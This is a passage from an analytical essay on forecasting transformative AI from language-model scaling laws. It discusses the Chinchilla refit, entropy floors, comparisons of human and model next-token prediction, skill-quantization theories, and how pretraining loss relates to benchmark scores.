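Besiroglu and colleagues recovered data for 240 of the Chinchilla training runs from the published figure, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its colour. Their fit differed from the original mainly because the original fitting program had stopped too early. Hoffmann's team confirmed that they had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made improvements small enough to trigger the program's stopping rule. The published formula was also less accurate because the paper rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28.

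The table compares the two fits, using unrounded constants. The last three rows apply them to the earlier example of a 10,000-token paper and a slowdown factor of 50, which requires a reducible loss of 0.0088 nats per token.

| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E (nats per token) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Chinchilla's reducible loss (nats per token) | 0.23 | 0.16 |
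| Parameters for the paper | 570 trillion | 290 trillion |
| Training tokens for the paper | 2 × 10^17 | 3.5 × 10^15 |
| Compute for the paper (FLOP) | 7 × 10^32 | 6 × 10^30 |

The refit lowers the compute requirement by a factor of more than 100. Most of the reduction comes from needing less text, because extra text reduces the loss faster with the larger β. The model would need about half as many parameters and about one sixtieth as much text.

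E doesn't appear in the formula for compute, but it affects the other constants because the fitting program chooses all five together. Suppose that a hundredfold increase in compute lowers a model's loss from 2.20 to 2.00 nats. If E is 1.69, the reducible loss falls from 0.51 to 0.31, or by 39%. At that rate, reaching 0.009 takes about another 10^14 times the compute. If E is 1.82, the reducible loss falls from 0.38 to 0.18, or by 53%, and reaching 0.009 takes about another 10^8 times the compute. The same measured losses therefore give forecasts that differ by a factor of a million. A real fit is less sensitive than this because it has to match hundreds of runs at once.

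A higher E therefore tends to make the forecast date earlier, as it did in the test by Convergence Analysis. The refit is still far too imprecise to confirm that a model has reached the target. The standard error of E is 0.03 nats, more than three times the target, and reading losses from colours is accurate only to about 0.01 nats. The standard error is also valid only if the formula is right, so it doesn't account for losses following a different curve at larger scales.

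### Does E describe the language or the model?

A reader of *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* objected that E is not necessarily related to the entropy of text. On this view, E is only the loss that one kind of model approaches when trained in a particular way on a particular dataset.

Barnett largely agreed but argued that the limit should equal the entropy if the class of models is rich enough, because entropy can be defined as the limit reached by increasingly capable predictors. Barnett acknowledged that real models probably wouldn't reach it, because they can use only a limited amount of context.

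Some evidence supports convergence. Scheibner and colleagues tested public models from different developers, with different tokenizers, and found nearly identical losses on long contexts. But all of the models were transformers and could fail to predict the same patterns, so their similar losses don't show that they are close to the entropy of human text.

Limited context is less of a problem if the aim is to find the entropy for that length of context. The harder problem is that Barnett's reply concerns the limit itself, while E comes from a curve fitted to models of up to 16 billion parameters, which are far from that limit. Even if unlimited transformers would match human text exactly, the curve could give the wrong value for E.

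### Does the floor depend on what the predictor knows?

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats the floor on loss as fixed, regardless of a model's size or training data. This is true for a given source of text and a given context.

A predictor may also know things that the context doesn't reveal. Suppose a newspaper report is about to give the result of a football match, and a win, a draw and a loss are equally likely from what the report has said so far. The result then has an entropy of 1.58 bits. For someone who watched the match, it has an entropy of zero. In general, if Y is the next token, X is the context and W is the additional knowledge,

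H(Y | X, W) = H(Y | X) − I(Y; W | X)

where H is the entropy and I is the amount of information that W gives about Y beyond what X already gives. Extra knowledge can lower the floor but never raise it.

A model that trained on reports of the match, like the spectator, already knows what happened. For this reason, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty* tests models on recent web pages, which are less likely to overlap with their training data. Scheibner and colleagues also included dated news articles to test models on text published after training. The floor will generally be higher for new articles than for articles about events the model has already read about.

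The same choice affects the judge in the Direct Approach. If the judge knows only the context, the uncertainty about the match is irreducible, and a model that gives each result a probability of one third has no reducible loss from it. If the judge also knows the result, the uncertainty counts as a difference between the model and the human writer, so it becomes part of the reducible loss.

For a 10,000-token paper, a target of 0.0088 nats per token allows a total difference of 88 nats. A result with three equally likely outcomes adds 1.1 nats. If the judge already knew the paper's findings, 80 such results would use up the 88 nats, even if the model predicted the rest of the text perfectly.

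## What would a human-level loss be, if people predict text worse than models do?

Even small language models predict web text better than people do, although people write far more coherently. A forecaster who can't measure the entropy of text could use people's loss at predicting text as the target instead, but a model that reached it would match people at prediction and not necessarily at writing.

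### Where the figure of 12 comes from

In 2020, soon after OpenAI presented GPT-3, users of the forum LessWrong discussed where a person would fall on its loss curve. One user worried that predicting internet text as well as people do might require human-level general intelligence, in which case scaling up GPT-3 would eventually produce it. If GPT-3 already predicted text better than people, this hypothesis would be wrong, because GPT-3 clearly lacked many human abilities.

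One of the two figures for human perplexity used in the discussion came from OpenAI, which put it at about 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0 without worked examples. OpenAI cited no source for the human figure, and the test's makers had kept only passages whose last word people could guess. One user nevertheless concluded that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person, and calculated that halving GPT-3's loss would take 2.2 million times its training compute. The user's dates for such a training run ranged from 2027, if the largest runs kept growing at their recent pace, to 2038, when falling costs would bring the price down to $1 billion.

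The other figure was a perplexity of 12 per word, which Steve Omohundro compared in a presentation with GPT-3's 20.5. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the 12 to a 2017 study by Xiaoyu Shen and colleagues, who asked people to rate sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human). Shen's team calculated a score by dividing the number of 3s by the number of 0s. They fitted a cubic curve to the scores and perplexities of several language models, then extended it to the score of human sentences. The best of those models was a small LSTM, a kind of neural network that predates the transformer, so the curve had to extend far beyond the data.

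The perplexity of 12 therefore reflects how human the sentences looked rather than how well people predicted them. It would also be surprisingly low for human prediction, since at 5.1 to 5.6 characters per word it equals 0.64 to 0.70 bits per character, well below the 1.22 bits that Ren and colleagues estimated from people's guesses.

### People and models on the same text

Shlegeris and colleagues built two online games to compare people with language models. In the accuracy game, the player read the start of a random web page and guessed the next token. The game then revealed the correct token and asked for the one after it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every player.

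Practice made little difference. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy ranged from 26% to 32%.

Players didn't know exactly how the models' vocabulary divides words into tokens, which may explain some of the gap. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was because tokenization had held the players back or because the filter had removed things that models predict unusually well, such as rare names. Some of the pages might also have been in the models' training data, but this probably mattered little, because the open models the researchers checked were about equally accurate on training text and held-out text.

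An earlier experiment by Ariel Goldstein and colleagues had a similar result on a podcast transcript. The combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for OpenAI's GPT-2.

The same researchers' original forum post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, gave GPT-3's accuracy as 49% instead of 56%. Both figures are far above the players' average.

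### Inferring probabilities from bets

Loss, unlike accuracy, depends on how much probability the predictor gave to the correct token. A person can't write down a probability for every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000, so players of the perplexity game compared two tokens at a time. They read up to 120 tokens of a web page and saw two candidates for the next token, one of them correct. They then chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that the first candidate was correct.

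Each answer gives a ratio. A player who gives "dog" 80% against "cat" considers "dog" four times as likely. The probability of the correct token y follows from its ratios to all the tokens x in the vocabulary, because the probabilities have to add up to 1:

h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y), where r(x, y) = h(x)/h(y)

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and the player thinks "cat" is a quarter as likely as "dog" and "horse" is a twentieth as likely as "dog". The likelihoods relative to "dog" sum to 1 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 1.3, so the player's probability for "dog" is 1/1.3, or about 77%.

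With a real vocabulary, this would take about 50,000 questions per context. Shlegeris and colleagues instead sampled a few alternatives from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. They divided each ratio by the probability GPT-2 small gave the alternative, so that the sample could represent the whole vocabulary. They also combined the answers of all 54 participants as if everyone assigned the same probabilities.

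When the alternatives come from a model, a player could try to spot the model's choice instead of judging which word fits better. The researchers designed the scoring so that players would do best by reporting the plain ratio, but some players found the scoring hard to understand.

From 1,640 comparisons, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated that people had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small. Several features of the game make the size of the gap unreliable:

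- The estimate is very sensitive to calibration. Suppose the correct token has 100 rivals, each 1/99 as likely. A player who answers 99% every time gives the correct token a probability of about 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. A player who always picks the right side but answers 90% gives it only 8%, for a loss of 3.6 bits.
- Players could choose from only 11 answers. The researchers rounded the models' answers in the same way for comparison. Coarser rounding made the models much worse but barely affected the human estimate, which suggests that the players' finer distinctions carried little information.
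- The game used only 120 contexts, and the loss varies a lot from one token to the next.
- With about ten alternatives per context, the sample often misses rare ones that would add a lot to the sum. This makes the loss look too low. In tests on models, the error reached about 0.5 bits even with 40 alternatives.
- Players again had to judge fragments of words and punctuation, although leaving out the contexts where the correct token wasn't a whole word didn't change the conclusion.

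One reader of the forum post scored 747 points on 40 questions, almost the same as GPT-2 small's 755, and lost the most points by failing to distinguish 90% from 99%. Roger later wrote in the comments that the original results were slightly overstated. Roger was less sure about the comparison with GPT-2 small, but remained confident that the smallest base models in practical use predict text far better than people. The game supports that ranking, but doesn't measure human loss precisely enough for it to serve as a target.

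### What reading times reveal

Researchers can also study human prediction by measuring reading times, without asking people to guess. People read expected words faster than unexpected ones, so researchers can test how well a model's loss on each word explains how long readers spend on that word.

Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. Among stronger models, those that predict text better explain reading times worse. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) shows the same reversal in two datasets, one of people revealing a text word by word and one of people's eye movements as they read newspaper editorials. Oh and Linzen argue that many words are much more predictable to the stronger models than to human readers.

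One reason people predict text worse than models do is long-term memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A model is therefore likely to predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers never learned the name or have forgotten it. In reading-time data, proper names were much more predictable to models than to people, and the gap was wider for larger models.

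The other is short-term memory. A transformer can look up any earlier word in its context, including words thousands of positions back. When a passage appears twice in a text, models give the words of the second copy probabilities near one. People predict the repeated words less accurately, and they don't read them as fast as they would if they remembered the passage word for word. Limiting a model's access to earlier words, or training it on less text, makes its predictions fit people's reading times better.

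Oh and Linzen call the evidence observational and preliminary, because most of the reading experiments used ordinary texts and didn't vary the demands on memory in a controlled way. If they are right, much of the models' advantage comes from remembering more facts, phrases and earlier words than any reader could.

Reading times and deliberate guesses also provide different evidence about how people predict text. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, tested whether reading times were better explained by GPT-2's probabilities or by probabilities estimated from people's guesses of the next word. GPT-2's did better on four of six measures, partly because a sample of fewer than 100 human guesses can't distinguish an unlikely word from a very unlikely one.

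Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared a family of models with people's completions of 3,085 sentences. Larger models generally matched people's guesses better, up to the largest model tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. But even the best model gave a probability of only about 25% to words that three in four people supplied.

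So there is no single loss at which a model predicts like a person. Past a certain point, a lower loss makes a model less like human readers, but in these experiments the larger models were more like human guessers.

### Is the comparison fair?

Many comments on the forum post discussed whether the accuracy and perplexity games measured human prediction. A commenter named Jacob argued that the games tested an unnatural skill. A model outputs its probabilities directly, whereas a player has to read a screen, work out what to expect and turn that into a choice. The brain might predict words very well without giving the player access to those predictions. Jacob suggested that GPT-3 would also fail if it had to play in a robot body, through a camera and a mouse, without further training. Another commenter noted that the Go players who lost to the program AlphaGo had trained for years.

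A commenter named Jay replied that calculators beat people at arithmetic even though calculators don't have to read the numbers from a page. The comparison that matters in practice is how well each performs with an interface that suits it.

Nair and Oh's results give Jacob some support, since a person's stated guess evidently doesn't capture everything they expect while reading. But the results don't show that these unstated expectations would have a lower loss than a model's. Another commenter suggested that people might be much better than GPT-3 at predicting what a writer means but much worse at predicting the exact wording, which has a large effect on perplexity.

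Jacob proposed estimating the human loss from human abilities instead. Researchers would test people on reading, writing and mathematics, then find the loss of a model with the same scores. This doesn't help the forecast, because it assumes that equal ability implies equal loss, and the forecast needs to establish the link between loss and ability.

Barnett, who later developed the Direct Approach with Besiroglu, accepted that the games compared people with models on the task the models were trained to do, but objected to calling the models superhuman at language modelling. He argued that a robot trained to imitate tennis players reaches human level when it plays as well as they do, not when it can predict their next muscle movement. He thought a better standard was the perplexity at which a judge can no longer reliably tell long generated texts from human ones.

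The researchers replied that they wanted to compare people and models on the quantity that training minimises, regardless of how good the resulting text was. A commenter named Rohin added that longer passages wouldn't reverse the result because, by the chain rule, a model that predicts each token better also predicts the whole passage better.

The counterargument was that an article by a person is a likely sample of human writing, while an incoherent article by a model is one no person would write. Rohin objected that this makes people unbeatable by definition, because the standard is whatever people write.

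Both sides are partly right, because predicting and writing are different tasks. A predictor has to spread probability over every plausible wording, while a writer needs only one. Suppose people end a sentence with one of four equally common words, so the entropy is 2 bits. A person always writes one of the four but, when predicting what others will write, gives 85% to their own favourite and 5% to each of the others. A model gives 24.75% to each of the four words and spreads the remaining 1% over nonsense.

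| | Loss (bits) | Reducible loss (bits) | Nonsense when writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3.30 | 1.30 | Never |
| Model | 2.01 | 0.01 | 1 sentence in 100 |

Across 1,000 such sentences, the model predicts human text better by about 1,290 bits in total, as Rohin's argument implies. It also writes about ten sentences that no person would write, but those errors hardly affect its loss.

### Three meanings of human-level loss

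"Human-level loss" can therefore refer to three different things:

| Meaning | Where it lies | Have models reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| The loss of a person predicting text | Above the loss of even small modern models | Yes |
| The loss at which a model writes as well as people | Below a person's loss, but above the entropy of the text | It depends on the length and kind of text |
| Zero reducible loss | At the entropy of the text | No |

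In the 2020 discussion, Omohundro used Shen's perplexity figure of 12 as a measure of how well people predict text, but Shen was trying to estimate the perplexity at which a model's sentences would look human. The researchers told Barnett that the proposed standard resembled the method they had criticised.

Even a human writer might not have zero reducible loss. Rohin didn't expect to pass for a random internet author if the judge could learn from experience, because the judge would notice a single writer's habits. Matching the whole range of human writing is harder than writing as well as one person.

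The Direct Approach sets its target by how long a model's text can pass for human, so it never uses the loss of a person predicting text. This avoids the problems with calibration and tokens. The success of small models in the prediction games refutes the idea that a model has human-level general ability once it predicts text as well as people do, but it doesn't refute the Direct Approach, which requires a much lower loss.

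Human skill at prediction may still affect the forecast through the slowdown factor. A judge who predicts human text poorly may also miss clues that a model wrote a passage, which would raise the slowdown factor and lower the estimated compute for transformative AI.

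## What has a model learned when its average loss falls slightly?

Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25 nats per token, and the Direct Approach estimates that a model could write a 10,000-token research paper once its reducible loss fell to about 0.009. The difference is less than a quarter of a nat per token, so forecasters who use this method assume that very small falls in average loss can bring large gains in ability.

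### The last fractions of a bit

The best-known argument for this assumption comes from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) soon after OpenAI presented GPT-3. Models learn the easiest and most common regularities of text first, and each later stage saves less:

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
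| 3 to 4 | Spelling, punctuation and plurals |
| Below 3 | Which words occur together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | Enough word order for some sentences to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns and genre, so that a few sentences sound human |

After that, errors that any reader would notice barely affect the average loss. In one of Branwen's examples, Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that guesses between "he" and "she" adds one bit of loss on that word, or about 0.014 bits per character over the 73-character sentence. Writing that someone is dead ten sentences after calling them alive adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

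Branwen estimated that humans predict text with a loss of about 0.7 bits per character, more than 0.4 bits lower than the models of the time. Since those models had already learned the easy regularities, Branwen argued, the remaining improvement had to come from learning about causality, common sense, people's motives and the direction of a long argument.

People actually predict text much worse than that, but the argument works equally well with the entropy of the text as the end point.

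Branwen's main evidence was that GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 had not learned to do. Branwen estimated that the loss had halved between the two models, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the fall was only about a quarter, and the two models were tested on different text. The correction helps the argument, because the new ability came with a smaller fall in loss than Branwen had estimated.

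Branwen also gave reasons for doubt. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists. A model might also keep lowering its loss by absorbing facts and surface patterns, without ever learning to reason.

### Why the average is ambiguous

The second doubt is partly a matter of arithmetic. The average loss weights every improvement by how often it applies, regardless of its importance.

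Suppose a model learns to tell whether a step in a proof follows from the one before. This lowers the loss by 2 nats at one token in 10,000, enough to raise the probability of the correct token from 10% to 74%. The average loss falls by 0.0002 nats. Suppose instead that the model learns a stylistic habit, such as how often writers put a comma before "and". This lowers the loss by 0.01 nats at a tenth of all tokens, enough to raise the probability of the correct token from 50% to 50.5%. The average loss falls by 0.001 nats, five times as much.

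We therefore can't tell from the average loss whether a fall of 0.001 nats came from five skills as valuable as checking a proof or from one habit that nobody would notice.

Branwen compares the last bits to the decisions in a person's life. Almost everyone performs everyday actions well, but a single bad decision among millions can put someone in prison. A small improvement in average decision-making can therefore matter a great deal if it affects the rare, important choices, but it could come entirely from everyday actions.

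Branwen's argument is stronger if models run out of easy regularities, but text has a very large supply of them, including obscure names, local facts and the conventions of rare genres. A model can keep learning these while it learns to reason.

### Skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the idea that networks learn common things first. It assumes that prediction depends on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta. In the model, a network has either learned a quantum or not, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. When quanta are ranked by how often they are useful, their frequencies follow a power law in which the quantum ranked k helps with a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+α).

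If every quantum saves the same amount wherever it applies, the reducible loss after learning the first n quanta is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others. Adding up those frequencies gives

reducible loss ∝ 1/n^α

If each quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the network's parameter count, and the loss follows a power law in that count. The smooth loss curve is then the sum of many small steps.

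Michaud and colleagues trained a network on an artificial dataset of 500 tasks. Each input named a task and gave a string of 100 bits. The network had to learn which three bits mattered for that task and determine whether the number of ones among them was odd or even. The loss on any one task stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, at different times for different tasks, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law.

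In this model, a later fall in loss reflects more new skills, or quanta, than an earlier fall of the same size, because each new skill is rarer than the last. With the Chinchilla law's exponent of 0.34 for parameters, halving the reducible loss takes about 8 times as many quanta. This supports part of Branwen's argument, but the model implies only that later quanta are rarer. An obscure village's postcode and an unusual method of proof count equally if they help predict the same number of tokens.

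The number of skills, or quanta, needed to halve the loss also depends on the estimated floor. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on the Pythia models, a public family of different sizes. That is close to the exponents from OpenAI's early fits, which had no floor. With an exponent of 0.083, halving the loss would take about 4,200 times as many quanta, instead of 8 times as many.

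To look for quanta in real text, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 predicted from their measured loss curve. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with both that prediction and the −1.34 predicted from the Chinchilla exponent.

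### Looking for the steps

Michaud and colleagues found that in real text, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes, rather than dropping once as in the artificial tasks. They suggest that several quanta help with the same token, but acknowledge that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation. They say their "riskiest assumption" is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

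*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a way to study examples that need several skills. The method splits the change in each example's loss by the direction in which the network's parameters are moving. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves revealed only which digit the model was predicting. The split curves also revealed when it learned to carry.

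*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on real text. It tracked the loss on individual tokens in their contexts across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. A typical token's loss stayed high, dropped over a short part of training, and then levelled off. The drops had similar shapes but became less frequent as training went on. Wang and colleagues used the timing of the drops and one typical shape to reconstruct closely how fast the average loss fell.

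This is good evidence that the smooth average combines many local improvements. It's weaker evidence for discrete skills, because a token isn't a skill, and because Wang and colleagues fitted a single S-shaped curve to each token, which picks out one main drop even if there were several smaller ones. But researchers can use their method to investigate a small fall in loss by finding the tokens responsible and seeing what they have in common.

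*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) derives a smooth power law another way, from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Models based on discrete skills match its results only when features overlap little, which may not be true of language models.

The quantization model's predictions about data are also unreliable. It predicts that if the exponent for parameters is α, the exponent for data or training steps should be α/(1+α). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that this is usually too low for training steps. For data, the original Chinchilla fit gives 0.28, fairly close to the predicted 0.25, but the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 0.37, against a predicted 0.26. The refit's exponents for parameters and data are nearly equal, as *Physics of Skill Learning* predicts for a "Domino" model, in which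 each skill starts to be learned once the previous one is finished.

### Is frequency enough to predict the order?

If a model learned skills purely in order of how often they help with prediction, a forecaster could use that frequency to estimate when it would acquire each one. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) argue that difficulty matters too, and that it depends on what the network already knows. Computing x^8 is hard to learn directly but much easier for a network that can already square a number. They propose that the next skill a network learns is the one with the highest ratio of frequency to remaining difficulty.

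Minniti and colleagues tested this theory on artificial tasks, including composite tasks that built on the answers to simpler ones. Networks learned the simpler tasks first when the composite tasks were only slightly more common. But when the composite tasks were five times as common, networks learned most of them first, apparently through shortcuts. So a low loss on a complex task doesn't establish that a network has learned the general skills a person would use for it. The researchers haven't tested the theory on natural language or large models.

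Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, examined the order in which real language models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters learn skills. They wrote 91 small tasks, from copying a word to translating it and then reversing its letters, and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. The order was similar even for models trained on different data, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Models learned copying first, then simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic was among the last.

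In 54 of 76 comparisons, models learned a composite task no earlier than either of its parts. They learned it before one part in 19 comparisons and before both parts in 3. The overall order supports the early stages of Branwen's account. But even the hardest of these tasks are far easier than research, and most of the models could learn the simple ones at a loss well above the forecasters' target.

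The limited supply of text that Branwen worried about may also prevent models from learning some rare skills. In the quantization model, a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn a quantum. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this to training on repeated text and points out that repetition adds no new rare skills. Under these assumptions, if an unusual kind of reasoning appears too few times in all available text, a larger model won't learn it from that text.

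### From excess loss to combinations of skills

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) connects reducible loss to ability without assuming that skills are all-or-nothing. It starts from a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A model that gives each group a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 nats on the question of who feared violence. All of that loss is reducible, because a reader has no doubt that "they" means the councilmen.

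Arora and Goyal imagine adding multiple-choice questions of this kind to every passage. They assume that the average loss on these questions stays close to the reducible loss on ordinary text, for example within 10%. They also assume that understanding each passage takes a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a large set. Understanding Winograd's sentence takes knowledge of pronouns, causes, permits and demonstrations.

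Because each passage mixes skills at random, a model's mistakes can't be too concentrated in a few skills. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 5% of passages and each passage needs eight skills. By the main theorem, at least 80% of skills then have a failure rate of at most about 17%. If the model makes mistakes on 10% of passages, the limit rises to about 31%.

The theorem also applies to combinations of skills. Each time the reducible loss halves, the guarantee extends to groups twice as large, from single skills to pairs, then to groups of four, then to groups of eight. Arora and Goyal estimate that each halving takes about ten times the parameters and ten times the data. With 10,000 skills there are about 10^32 groups of eight, far more than could appear in a training set of 10^13 tokens, so the model must handle combinations it has never seen.

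This would strongly link small falls in loss to new abilities, but it depends on the assumption about the questions. Learning a stylistic habit lowers a model's loss on text without helping it answer any question about what the text means. Arora and Goyal rule out this averaging problem by assuming that the loss on the questions stays close to the loss on the text.

They prove a weaker connection. If the reducible loss at some point in a text is ε nats, there is a two-choice question about the next word that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). At 0.0088 nats, that is at most 13%. But the question is only which of two long lists contains the next word, and this may have little to do with understanding, so the proof doesn't justify the larger assumption.

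### Science in a mixture of text

Pretraining data includes scientific papers along with recipes, news, advertisements and computer code. If papers make up 2% of the text, a fall of 0.1 nats in the loss on papers alone lowers the average by only 0.002 nats, while a fall of 0.01 nats in the loss on everything else alone lowers it by 0.0098 nats. The average could even fall while the model got worse at predicting papers.

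This matters for forecasts because developers may already have trained on most of the papers they can get. Additional text would then be mostly about other things, and training on it might lower the average loss without making the model much better at science.

Arora and Goyal allow for different kinds of text, which they call clusters, but say that their theory can't predict how fast the loss falls within each one. They assume that the clusters share a common set of skills. If so, a model could learn about causes from news reports and apply that to a physics paper. How much of this transfer happens is an empirical question.

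A forecaster could avoid the mixture by measuring loss only on papers, but would then need a separate scaling law with its own floor and exponent. If the reducible loss on papers fell with compute at an exponent of 0.10 instead of 0.154, reducing it from 0.25 to 0.009 nats would take about 100,000 times as much compute as in the original estimate. Barnett agreed that a law for scientific text would be better, but had no data for one.

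### Recall and working things out

Even a loss measured only on scientific papers would fall whether a model got better at recalling results it had read about or at working them out. A critic of Barnett's proposal suggested separating the two abilities by giving a model only what Isaac Newton could have known and seeing whether it arrives at his laws of motion.

Experimental evidence suggests that factual recall and reasoning don't always improve together. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models that divide many of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. Adding experts lowered the pretraining loss and kept improving the models' answers to trivia questions. On school mathematics problems, the models improved up to a point and then got worse, even though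 their pretraining loss was still falling.

Unrelated text probably isn't the whole explanation, because about two thirds of the training data was mathematical and scientific. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the extra experts gave the models more room to store facts but left each expert with less data to learn from. Among models with the same pretraining loss, those that used more experts per token were better at mathematics. All the models trained on 125 billion tokens, and the decline might start later if they trained on more.

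The strongest reply to the objection is that recall alone can't get the loss low enough. There are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers, and a model that memorised every sum would need far more space than one that had learned to add. Branwen argues that a model trained on enough varied text does better by learning the procedure, because it can't memorise every case. Arora and Goyal make a similar point about language in general by counting combinations. New text combines familiar things in unfamiliar ways, so a model that could only recall would keep assigning it too little probability.

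This reply is convincing when the loss is low enough, but it doesn't show what a model learned during any particular small fall. The average reducible loss limits how often a model can go badly wrong. Since reducible loss is never negative at a token, if it averages 0.25 nats, it can be 2 nats or more at no more than 1,250 tokens in 10,000. At the forecasters' target of 0.0088 nats, the limit is 44 tokens. That would be a large improvement, but whether a 10,000-token paper's result is right can depend on fewer than 44 tokens.

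## How well does pretraining loss predict scores on tests?

A forecast based on a target loss assumes that models with equal loss get equal test scores, and that forecasters can use existing models to predict scores at a lower loss. Researchers have compared models' losses with their test scores and found that models trained on the same data do get roughly equal scores at equal loss, but attempts to predict scores at a lower loss often fail.

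### Equal loss, equal scores

When Finnveden extrapolated GPT-3's test scores, he assumed that two models with the same loss have the same abilities, however they reached that loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues tested this assumption in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved copies during training, and gave every copy the same 12 tests.

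For each test, the scores of all three models fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. A small model after long training and a large model after short training scored about the same if their losses were equal. The same was true of 28 smaller models trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

On eight of the tests, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four were exam questions and school mathematics problems, each in English and in Chinese. The models did no better than chance on these until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four.

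Du and colleagues think the difference comes from how hard the tests are. RACE and MMLU are both multiple-choice tests, but RACE supplies a passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge of law, history, mathematics and other subjects.

The value of 2.2 applies only to this experiment because it is an average over one mixture of English and Chinese text, tokenized in one way.

### Compression and test scores

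In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared models that had much less in common. They tested 31 public base models from different developers, with different training data and tokenizers, on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. They also collected text to match each area: web pages for knowledge, Python code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematics. They used recent text to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it.

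Loss in bits per character is the average space a program would need to store each character of the text using the model's predictions. Models' average test scores rose almost in a straight line as this loss fell, with a correlation of −0.93. The line typically missed a model's average score by about 3 percentage points.

The relation between loss and scores was much weaker when the text did not match the test, as when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. When the models solved mathematics problems by writing programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than loss on either alone. This is a problem for forecasts that use a single scaling law for internet text, since loss on web pages predicts even school mathematics scores poorly.

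The straight line also covers a limited range. Huang and colleagues left out weak models, whose scores are close to chance and very noisy, so their line excludes the flat region that Du and colleagues found. At the other end, no score can exceed 100%. The average score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, was already above 80%, and the models were becoming harder to tell apart.

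### The effect of training data

To find out what determines the relation, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, changed one part of training at a time. They used more than 6,000 saved copies of models. Instead of scores, they measured test loss, which is the model's loss on the correct answer when it has read only the question. Test loss followed a curve of the form

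test loss ≈ K × (loss on general text − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on that data can reach on the general text and on the test, and K and κ are fitted constants.

Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer had little effect, and changing the model's size, context length or optimizer settings had almost none. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a quite different kind of network, made only a small difference. The table compares models of about 420 million parameters after training on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and C4 is a broader collection.

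| Training data | Network | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Transformer | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
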